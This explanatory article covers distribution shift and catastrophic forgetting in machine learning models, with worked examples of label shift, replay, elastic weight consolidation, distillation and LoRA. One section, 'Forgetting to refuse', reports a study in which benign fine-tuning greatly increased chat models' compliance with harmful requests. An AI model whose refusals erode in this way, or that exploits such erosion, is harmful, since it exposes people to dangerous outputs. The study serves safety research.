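# Continual adaptation and robustness of machine learning models under distribution shift

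## What is distribution shift, and what can be done about it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model is later used on. It happens when spammers reword their messages, a hospital buys new scanners, or a disease becomes rarer. A model that made few errors in testing can then make more, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Textbook methods assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collects early work that drops this assumption.

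Engineers respond in two broad ways. They can keep updating the model as the data change, but then they have to preserve what it could already do. Or they can try to build a robust model, one that performs well even on data unlike its training data. Which approach can work depends a good deal on what has shifted.

### Training, and what a test score is worth

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. In the standard supervised setting its developers have a set of examples, each a pair (x, y): an input x, such as an X-ray image, and the correct answer or label y, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Training then repeats one short cycle. The program runs the model on a small batch of examples, averages the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which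 the loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Training a large network takes a very large number of steps, and each depends only on the examples in its batch.

Developers want to minimise a model's average loss over all the cases it will ever handle, which statisticians call the risk. They cannot compute it, so they minimise the average loss over the training examples and then measure the error on examples they held back. This test error is a fair estimate of future error if the held-back examples and the future cases come independently from the same source. If the future cases come from a different source, the test error is still a fair estimate for the source of the held-back examples, but not for the future cases.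 Researchers call data from the training source in-distribution and data from a different source out-of-distribution.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), describes a case in which a classifier could have scored well without learning to detect a disease. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, all unrelated to the disease. Testing it on a held-out tenth of the samples would not have exposed the problem, because the same differences would have been present there.

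### Three ways for data to change

Write P(x, y) for the probability that input x and answer y occur together. Basic probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the split P(x)P(y|x), P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. In the other split, P(y)P(x|y), P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x|y) describes what inputs with that answer look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes the usual three kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor and holds another fixed.

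In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night, when a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argues that in principle such a shift need not harm a model. If a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the cancer risk of someone with given habits stays the same, so a model that had captured that risk correctly for all habits would need no repair. But real models are approximations, and training improves the approximation only where there are training examples. For example, a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve can be very accurate there and badly wrong further along.

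Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, during an outbreak, a larger share of clinic patients have the disease, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. The assumption that P(x|y) stays fixed suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. Someone who asks for "a coke" wants a particular brand in some parts of the United States and any soft drink in others. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a more serious example, in which a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. Whether such a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what the developers chose to record. If the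 inputs had included vaccination status, the relation between input and outcome might well have stayed the same, and the change would count as covariate shift (a severe one, since the training data contained no vaccinated patients).

No method can work without some assumption about which factor stays fixed. The textbook chapter gives an example in which the pictures stay exactly the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Every answer of the old classifier is now wrong, but only new labels could reveal this, because the incoming pictures look just as they would if nothing had changed.

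Real shifts seldom fit a single category. Holzinger and Colletti's *Drift Happens* (2026) used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013. Over those decades, hairstyles and clothes change, and so does what they indicate about the sitter's sex. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the resulting loss of accuracy to a mixture of covariate and concept shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) belongs to a line of theory that treats combined covariate and label shift as one case, partly because critics found either assumption alone too narrow for common tasks. The three categories are still useful because each has a different remedy.

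### A screening model that stays the same while its results change meaning

Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to work through with numbers. Suppose a screening model has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who don't). It screens 10,000 people in a population where one in ten is ill, then 10,000 in a population where one in a hundred is ill.

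| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
| False positive results | 900 | 990 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 50% | 8.3% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

A positive result is correct half the time in one population and only one time in twelve in the other. The model's weights are the same in both, and so are its sensitivity and specificity, because these depend on P(x|y), which label shift does not change. Overall accuracy is also the same, so a team that monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

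Correcting the probability takes only arithmetic, with no retraining. The odds of disease after a positive result equal the odds before the test multiplied by a factor that depends only on sensitivity and specificity. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the odds before the test fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds after a positive result therefore fall from 1:1 to 1:11, a probability of 8.3%. Storkey accordingly calls label shift of a known size easy to correct. If the new prevalence is unknown, it has to be estimated, which under certain conditions is possible from the model's own outputs.

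Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, apply the same arithmetic to a publicly released model that looks for heart disease in electrocardiograms. They ran it on 45,878 patients from a hospital outside its training data. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, the model's average predicted probability was 40%, but only 5.1% of patients had the condition. The average was also too high on the model's own benchmark data, at 34% against a true 5.3%, so the change of hospital was not the cause. The raw outputs behaved roughly as if half of all patients were ill. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the odds of the condition in the training data largely fixed the inflated probabilities, without using any outcomes from the new hospital. This correction could not have improved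 how the model ranks patients, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

### Updating the model

The smallest update to a model changes its decision threshold and leaves its weights unchanged. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently alongside human readers at two London screening services in 2023. They had used data from 2016 to set its threshold, the score above which it recommends calling a woman back for further tests. Within about two weeks, it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its ability to distinguish cancers from normal breasts had held up, so the team raised the threshold, which lowered the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The fix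 was easy but partial, since the system's rate at the second service was still about twice the human reader's.

When adjusting a threshold is not enough, the model's weights have to change. Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so most training now happens in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large and varied body of data, and fine-tuning continues the gradient steps on a smaller, narrower set. For slow changes, such as gradual wear on a camera lens or new stories in a news stream, the textbook chapter recommends fine-tuning the existing weights with a few more steps on recent data. Those steps can damage abilities that the new data do not require, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

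One common way to measure how far an update has moved a model is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between its old and new output probabilities. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q assigns lower probability to outcomes that are common under P. If P is the 10% population in the screening example and Q is the 1% population, the divergence is 0.144 in natural logarithms, but swapping P and Q gives 0.071. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next words or pieces of words. Developers often add a KL penalty to the loss during fine-tuning to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

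Updating has a price beyond computing time. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also count energy, expert staff, the collection and cleaning of data, and the risk that comes with putting any new model into service. They weigh this against the cost of errors. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period, and write α = c/(eN). If training on one more period of data never changes the error rate by more than L, then over T periods the cheapest schedule contains at most

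T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 predictions a month, each error costs $10, retraining costs $14,400, and a further month of data shifts the error rate by at most one percentage point. Then α is 1.44, and over a year the bound is 12 − 12 = 0: the firm should leave the model alone. A direct check agrees. Retraining after six months could cut the error rate by at most six points, worth $600 a month for the remaining six months, or $3,600 in all. The weak spot is L, which nobody knows in advance when the data are shifting. But the calculation does explain why retraining at every detected shift, a conventional policy, can waste money.

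Sometimes a model can't be updated in time, or at all. Updating usually requires new labels, which can be slow to arrive. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with models and thresholds unchanged. All four had passed validation, and all four got worse. For a diagnostic system in outpatient clinics, the confirmed diagnoses needed to detect the decline arrived two to eight weeks late. Preserving a model's old abilities during an update is also much easier with the old training data, which may have been deleted because of privacy rules or licences. Some systems also have to act before any update is possible, such as a self-driving car in its first snowstorm.

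### Preparing the model in advance

The main attraction of a robust model is that it needs none of these things when the data changes. However, it requires more varied training data or a more demanding training procedure beforehand, and it is often less accurate on familiar data. Holzinger and Colletti compared networks trained from scratch on timestamped data with pretrained networks whose weights they froze, training only a small final component. The frozen networks declined more gradually as the gap between training and test dates widened, but they started from a lower level. According to Holzinger and Colletti, the features that make a model most accurate on its own period are often the ones that become outdated fastest. The better choice therefore depends on how long the model has to remain in use.

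Robustness alone cannot handle concept shift, in which the correct answer to the same input changes. A fixed model gives each input the same answer, or the same set of probabilities, so it cannot be right both before and after the change. Concept shift calls for new labels or an extra input that distinguishes the two situations. For other shifts, developers still have to guess which changes are coming, and preparing well for one change is weak evidence that a model will handle the rest. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) changed different parts of a simulated environment for agents that learn by trial and error, and the ranking of the methods depended on which part had changed.

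Neither robust training nor continual learning reliably fixes distribution shift, even when there is time to prepare. On one benchmark task that Holzinger and Colletti cite, sorting research papers by subject, performance drops by roughly 20% when the test papers are newer than the training papers, and neither method substantially closes the gap. A cruder option is to stop using the model. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, hospitals switched off a widely used sepsis alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic because the patients changed faster than it could follow.

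## Why do neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones?

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and different tasks depend on many of the same weights. Training on a new task changes these shared weights. When the batches contain only new examples, each gradient step lowers the loss on the new task even if it raises the loss on the old one.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe forgetting can be. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People forget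 much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the old pairs slowly, but a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task lost them abruptly.

### A model with two weights

Two weights are enough to reproduce the effect. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error (prediction minus target) times the input, and each training step is

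change in w = −(learning rate) × (error) × x

Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Both weights start at zero, and every training step adds the same amount to each until training stops at w = (1, 1). Task B has input (1, 0) and target 0. The model now predicts 1 for this input, so training lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight stays at 1 because its input is 0.

| | Weights | Prediction for A (target 2) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
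|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A solution to both | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The model has forgotten half of A's answer, although the weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Training on the two examples together would have reached those weights, but training on B alone cannot, because only A's example pushes the second weight up.

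The size of the damage follows from the update rule. One step on B changes the prediction for A by

−(learning rate) × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B)

where the dot product x_A · x_B multiplies the matching entries of the two inputs and adds the results. Here it is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero, and training on B would have left A alone whatever B's target was. With a target of 4, for example, the weights would have moved from (1, 1) to (3, −1), which still gives 2 for A. Mathematicians call two such inputs orthogonal.

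For small steps, roughly the same formula holds in a deep network, with the gradients of the model's outputs replacing the inputs. Two tasks interfere when they use the same weights in similar ways. French attributes forgetting to overlap between a network's internal representations. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learned from one example to a similar one. When early researchers reduced this overlap, their networks forgot less but also generalised less well.

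*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that lack of capacity can still cause forgetting. They trained small language models and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier kinds of text. A model first trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little capacity left, and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

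### Measuring forgetting

Suppose a model learns T tasks in order, and let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j just after it has trained on task i. Average accuracy is the mean of the final scores:

average accuracy = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T, j)

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

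A negative value means that later training did harm on balance, and a positive value means that it helped. Researchers also report forgetting. To calculate it, they subtract each earlier task's final score from its best score before the final stage, then average the differences over those tasks.

These averages can hide losses on individual tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which defined backward transfer, includes a run of 20 tasks with an average accuracy of 67.8% and a backward transfer of +0.4 percentage points, which indicates no net loss. But accuracy on the eighteenth task fell from 69.8% to 63.4% while the model learned the last two, and gains on other tasks offset the drop.

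### How much do language models forget?

Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single test. If a model forgets one US president's name and learns another's, its score does not change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards. It defines backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right, so the term covers only gains here.

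Many of the tests are multiple-choice, where a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong one looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a before training and b after, the expected share of lucky answers beforehand is (1 − a)/(k − 1), and the corrected figure is

forgetting = (share of right-to-wrong flips) − [(1 − a)/(k − 1)] × (1 − b)

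with negative results set to zero. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question flips from wrong to right. The raw figure is 10%. The correction is (0.20/3) × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper illustrates the correction with the same fall in accuracy but gives about 6%, which does not match its own formula.) Real models don't guess at random, and a model may well make the same guess before and after training, in which case the formula subtracts too much. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only answers that stayed the same across repeated runs, and the two measures agreed closely.

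They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models on close to 100 tests. Each pair is one model before and after further training. They call forgetting below 10% low, 10–20% moderate and above 20% high. The table gives the range of overall results for each kind of training. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering.

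| Further training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model, with one exception | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

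Most of these losses are low to moderate, far from the collapse of 1989, but they are percentages of all questions, including those the model never got right. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 8.5% during instruction tuning. By the same correction, it had known only about 50% of the answers beforehand, so it lost roughly one in six of the answers it had known. Larger models generally lost less. Losses were often highest in the "culture" category, but it contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

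Most of the exceptions were trained on narrow data. OpenMath2, trained on a large set of math problems, lost 28.8%, more than half of what it could do before. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the exception in the table, lost 21.4%, and two models trained to reason about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%. Models trained on a mixture of subjects tended to lose less.

These results do not show that sequential training is generally safe, because developers chose which models to release and had every reason to discard versions that lost too much of their earlier ability. Extensive pretraining probably also limits forgetting. French describes work from the early 1990s in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned.

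### Is the old knowledge erased?

Harmon and colleagues read the worst-performing models' answers and found that many of the failures had little to do with knowledge. Models trained on code sometimes wrapped the right answer in a Python program, or gave a number when the test asked for a letter. Some specialised models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given only a question, but much less when the prompt began with a few worked examples. The researchers accept that they may be measuring a failure to elicit knowledge the models still have.

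Researchers have long suspected that networks retain some of what they seem to have forgotten. French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that they often relearned the old material very quickly. Later work found cases where relearning was not fast, so not all forgetting could be explained this way. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) revived the idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In their experiments, accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, and brief retraining on half of the old data restored it. They call such losses spurious forgetting.

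In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can partly recover forgotten facts without seeing any old data again. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, split into groups A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then declined slowly, this time without recovering.

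A simplified model explains the collapse with the dot product from the two-weight example. Questions about different people's home towns look much alike, so the vectors that represent them share a common part, whose weight Palit and colleagues call α. Early in training, the model makes the same mistake on all the new facts, which is to expect answers from both halves. Correcting it moves the internal state h for every old fact in the same direction:

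rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

This common shift favours B's half of the answers, so the model stops giving A's. But A's facts keep their positions relative to one another, and most of the information survives. The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. The slow decline at the end comes instead from small changes specific to each fact that keep accumulating.

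Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the common shift from the small language model's outputs, and the collapse disappeared. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Recall of old facts again fell and recovered when the new facts were about invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall never recovered on its own, but removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of it. This is strong evidence that a loss of access can look like erasure, though it comes from only one pretrained model.

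A model may retain some trace of a fact in its weights yet fail to answer ordinary questions about it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, such as a metal that melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model finally answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46% when they used varied examples of each fact. They also tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained.

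### Words missing from the new data

Forgetting may also be concentrated in particular weights. A language model has a vector, called an output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of its internal state with every output embedding and converts the scores into probabilities. In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park found that much of the forgetting occurs in the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new data.

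Suppose an English-language model trains on Korean text. At each position, the gradient for the embedding of token t is

(p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h if it is not

where p_t is the probability the model gave to t. An English word that never appears in the Korean text only ever gets the second kind, so every step pushes its score down. The push is tiny, because p_t is tiny. But most developers train language models with a version of an algorithm called Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical recent size. A gradient that is minute but always points the same way therefore produces a step of nearly full size, and the embeddings of absent words drift steadily.

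Han and colleagues tested this by freezing one group of weights at a time while models trained on Korean. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51% in five of six settings, without reducing how much the models learned. In the sixth setting, the smallest model collapsed at the chosen learning rate. Freezing weights with equally small gradients elsewhere in the network made almost no difference.

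The finding gives developers a rough warning before training, because they can measure how much of the old text consists of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For one 410-million-weight model, that share was 34% for a mathematics corpus, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Training on each corpus raised the model's average loss on old text by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The measure ranked the corpora correctly for each of three models, but it could not predict the amount of forgetting from one model to another.

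Drift in the output embeddings explains little of the forgetting when the new data use familiar vocabulary. After fine-tuning on English instructions, freezing these embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two of three models and about 12% in the third. Most of the damage was in the body of the network, among weights that also store the new learning. Han and colleagues also tried to repair the drift by editing the embeddings after training, but this recovered under 5% of the loss. Palit and colleagues, by contrast, restored old facts by editing weights. The two groups edited different parts of the network and measured different things, so both results may well hold, but a method that recovers hidden facts may not repair a model's general command of its old language.

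### Forgetting to refuse

A model can lose a skill even when the new training data seem unrelated to it. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and their customers often fine-tune those models on their own harmless data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 such versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

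For Llama-3.1-8B, that share was 0.7% before fine-tuning. After 200 steps on general or coding instructions, it was between 34% and 59%, even though Cao and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they updated all the weights, it reached 54–84%. After training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions, it stayed at 0.3–1.4%. But training on mathematics raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

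The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions at the last token of the request. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The classifier shows that the information is present, but does not prove that the model uses it. Still, the results suggest that a repair should target the step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, since the recognition has survived.

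## How can a model learn new data without losing the old?

The most reliable way to update a model is to retrain it from scratch on all the old and new data. In the two-weight example above, this gives the weights (0, 2), which solve both tasks. But retraining repeats most of the original computation at every update and requires the old data. Continual learning methods try to approximate this result with less computation or less old data.

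### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into training on new data. After each task, developers save a sample of its examples in a buffer. Later batches combine some of these with new examples, and each gradient step lowers the average loss on both. Task A in the two-weight example has only one training example, so storing it makes replay identical to full retraining. Normally the buffer holds only a small part of the old data, and replay doesn't protect abilities that the sample doesn't cover.

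Even a small buffer can help a good deal. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) tested replay on a model that predicts the airflow around cars. After training on one set of designs, the model adapted to 31 new cases, which made its predictions worse for the old kind of design. Mixing in 10% of the old training cases cut its errors on 45 unseen designs of the old kind by 16–21%, compared with no replay. The reduction was 30–35% with half of the old cases and 36–42% with all of them, so the first tenth brought nearly half the benefit of replaying all the old cases. Choosing a varied tenth rather than a random one added only one or two percentage points to the reduction.

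The model also has to train on the buffer often enough. In *SuRe* (2025), language models learned a sequence of tasks with a buffer of 300 examples. With a random buffer, final accuracy was 73.4% with one old example for every two new ones, but 66.6% with one for every sixteen. Filling the buffer with examples the models had predicted poorly raised these figures to 74.2% and 68.4%, so at the lower rate, better selection recovered only 1.8 of the 6.8 points lost.

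Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that a moderate amount of replay helps a model learn new data, even though each replayed example takes up training time that a new one could have used. They trained language models on general web text and then on a target dataset, with the total number of steps fixed. In all three tests, the runs with the lowest loss on the target data kept some general text in the second stage. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following and 1.49 times as much for mathematics. For code, it was only 1.09 times, and the general text in that test contained almost no code.

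### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a summary of the old task instead of examples. When training on task A ends, the program records the weights w* and estimates how strongly A's predictions depend on each one. Its measure is the Fisher information:

F_i = average over A's inputs of [∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i]²

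where y is an output drawn from the model's own predictions. A large F_i means that a small change in weight i would change the predictions a lot. The program then trains on task B by minimising

L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on B. The second term works like a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value. F_i is the stiffness of one spring, and λ scales them all.

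In the two-weight example, w* is (1, 1) and B's loss is ½w₁². With squared error, each F_i is the square of the matching entry in A's input (1, 1), so both are 1. With λ = 1, the program minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

B's loss pulls w₁ towards 0 while the spring pulls it towards 1, so it settles at 0.5. Only its own spring acts on w₂, so it stays at 1. The weights end up at (0.5, 1), which solves neither task.

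The trouble is that this formula uses only part of the Fisher information. The complete version is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, and EWC normally keeps only the diagonal, where each weight is paired with itself. For task A, all four entries are 1, and the full penalty is

(λ/2) [(w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)]² = (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

This is zero whenever the weights add up to 2, which is all that task A requires. It therefore stays zero if the first weight falls to 0 and the second rises to 2.

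| Penalty | Weights | Prediction for A (target 2) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Full matrix, any λ above zero | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Without the off-diagonal entries, the penalty counts each change separately, even when one would cancel out the other. A larger λ doesn't help because the errors on A and B always add up to 1, and λ only determines how that total is split between them. Developers use the diagonal anyway because the full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. The full matrix is exact here only because the model is linear. In a deep network, it describes the effect of small changes near w* and becomes less accurate as the weights move away.

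EWC needs only two stored numbers per weight. For a long sequence of tasks, developers can keep a running total, F_total ← γF_total + F_new, where a γ below 1 gradually loosens the oldest constraints. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested EWC on an agent that learns by trial and error. Without EWC, the agent's backward transfer was −0.904, an almost complete loss of earlier tasks. EWC did not fully solve the problem. Another agent, which learned from a replay buffer, kept its old skills as long as the buffer held enough samples from the old tasks.

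Choosing λ is also difficult. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) describes searching over five values for each task and extending the search up to three times when the best value was at the edge of the range. Evaluating each value requires test data from the old tasks, which a developer using EWC may not have.

The new task may also need weights that the penalty protects. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama model to write summaries and to complete code. The two tasks relied on largely different weights when a separate copy was trained for each, but the important weights overlapped more when one copy was trained on both in turn.

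### Copying the old model's answers

Distillation preserves the model's outputs while letting its weights change freely. Developers keep a frozen copy of the old model and add a loss term that grows as the new model's outputs diverge from the copy's. In the best-known version, *Learning without Forgetting* by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, the frozen copy processes the new task's inputs, so developers don't need any old examples.

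The choice of inputs matters a great deal. In the two-weight example, the old model predicts 1 for B's input, while B's target is 0. Giving the two equal weight leads to (0.5, 1), the same failure as before. If the old model instead processes A's input, it answers 2, and matching that answer while learning B leads to (0, 2). (Li and Hoiem give each task its own output layer, which avoids such direct contradictions, but their method still compares the two models only on new inputs.)

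Language models can produce suitable inputs themselves, because they can generate text that resembles their training data. Marek and colleagues used this to combine replay with distillation. They froze a copy of the model, sampled text from it, and fine-tuned on

(loss on new data) + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ current model)

with the KL divergence measured on the sampled text. In their simplest test, a model with two million weights learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort them, and add them modulo 1,000, in that order. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill, but training that included self-generated examples preserved them all.

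Marek and colleagues then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Llama's original training data is not public, but the model produced plausible beginnings of articles, stories and programs when given only the marker that opens a text. With the KL term applied to these samples, the model learned Verilog with almost no drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Public training text for a different model, OLMo 3, worked equally well.

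But when they trained Llama to predict the OLMo text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest this made the model learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL term only penalizes changes in its predictions.

*InstructReplay* (2026) also tested text that chat models generate from an opening marker, this time while the models were learning new facts. In at least two of six settings, the models still lost about 11 percentage points on general tests. Generating the samples took little compute, about two GPU-hours or less per model, and developers could reuse them for other subjects. Most of Marek and colleagues' own experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task. Self-generated replay looks promising when the old data is missing, but developers still have to test the result on the abilities they care about.

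### Adding separate weights

A developer can also freeze the old weights and store the new learning in separate ones. In the two-weight example, the model could keep (1, 1) for task A and add a correction of (−1, 0) whenever it handles task B. Both answers would then be right, but the model needs a signal for when to apply the correction.

LoRA, the usual method for language models, replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB, where only the thin matrices A and B are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Storing a separate add-on for each task takes little space, and unloading the add-on restores the original model exactly.

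This protection disappears when one add-on stays active for all inputs, because AB then changes the output for old inputs as well as new ones, even though W is frozen. In a test by Marek and colleagues, a model with 205 million weights fine-tuned on mathematical text learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. O-LoRA, a variant, is meant to reduce the interference by confining each task's changes to directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks.

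Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, leave all the model's weights alone and edit its hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. They replace a hidden state h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R has far fewer rows than h has entries. Rh gives a few coordinates of h, Wh + b gives the values they should have for the new task, and Rᵀ maps the difference back into h. The rest of h stays the same. Similar tasks share one of these edits. Each task also has its own small edit in the deepest layers, and later tasks cannot overwrite it.

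Tasks that share an edit can still interfere. Hossen and colleagues prove that if learning a new task shifts the model's outputs on an old task's prompts by a KL divergence of K, the old task's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 thus allows a change of at most 0.1. However, training limits the divergence on the new task's data, which doesn't guarantee a low divergence on old prompts. CRAFT also keeps some old prompts, partly to train a classifier that identifies which task a new prompt belongs to.

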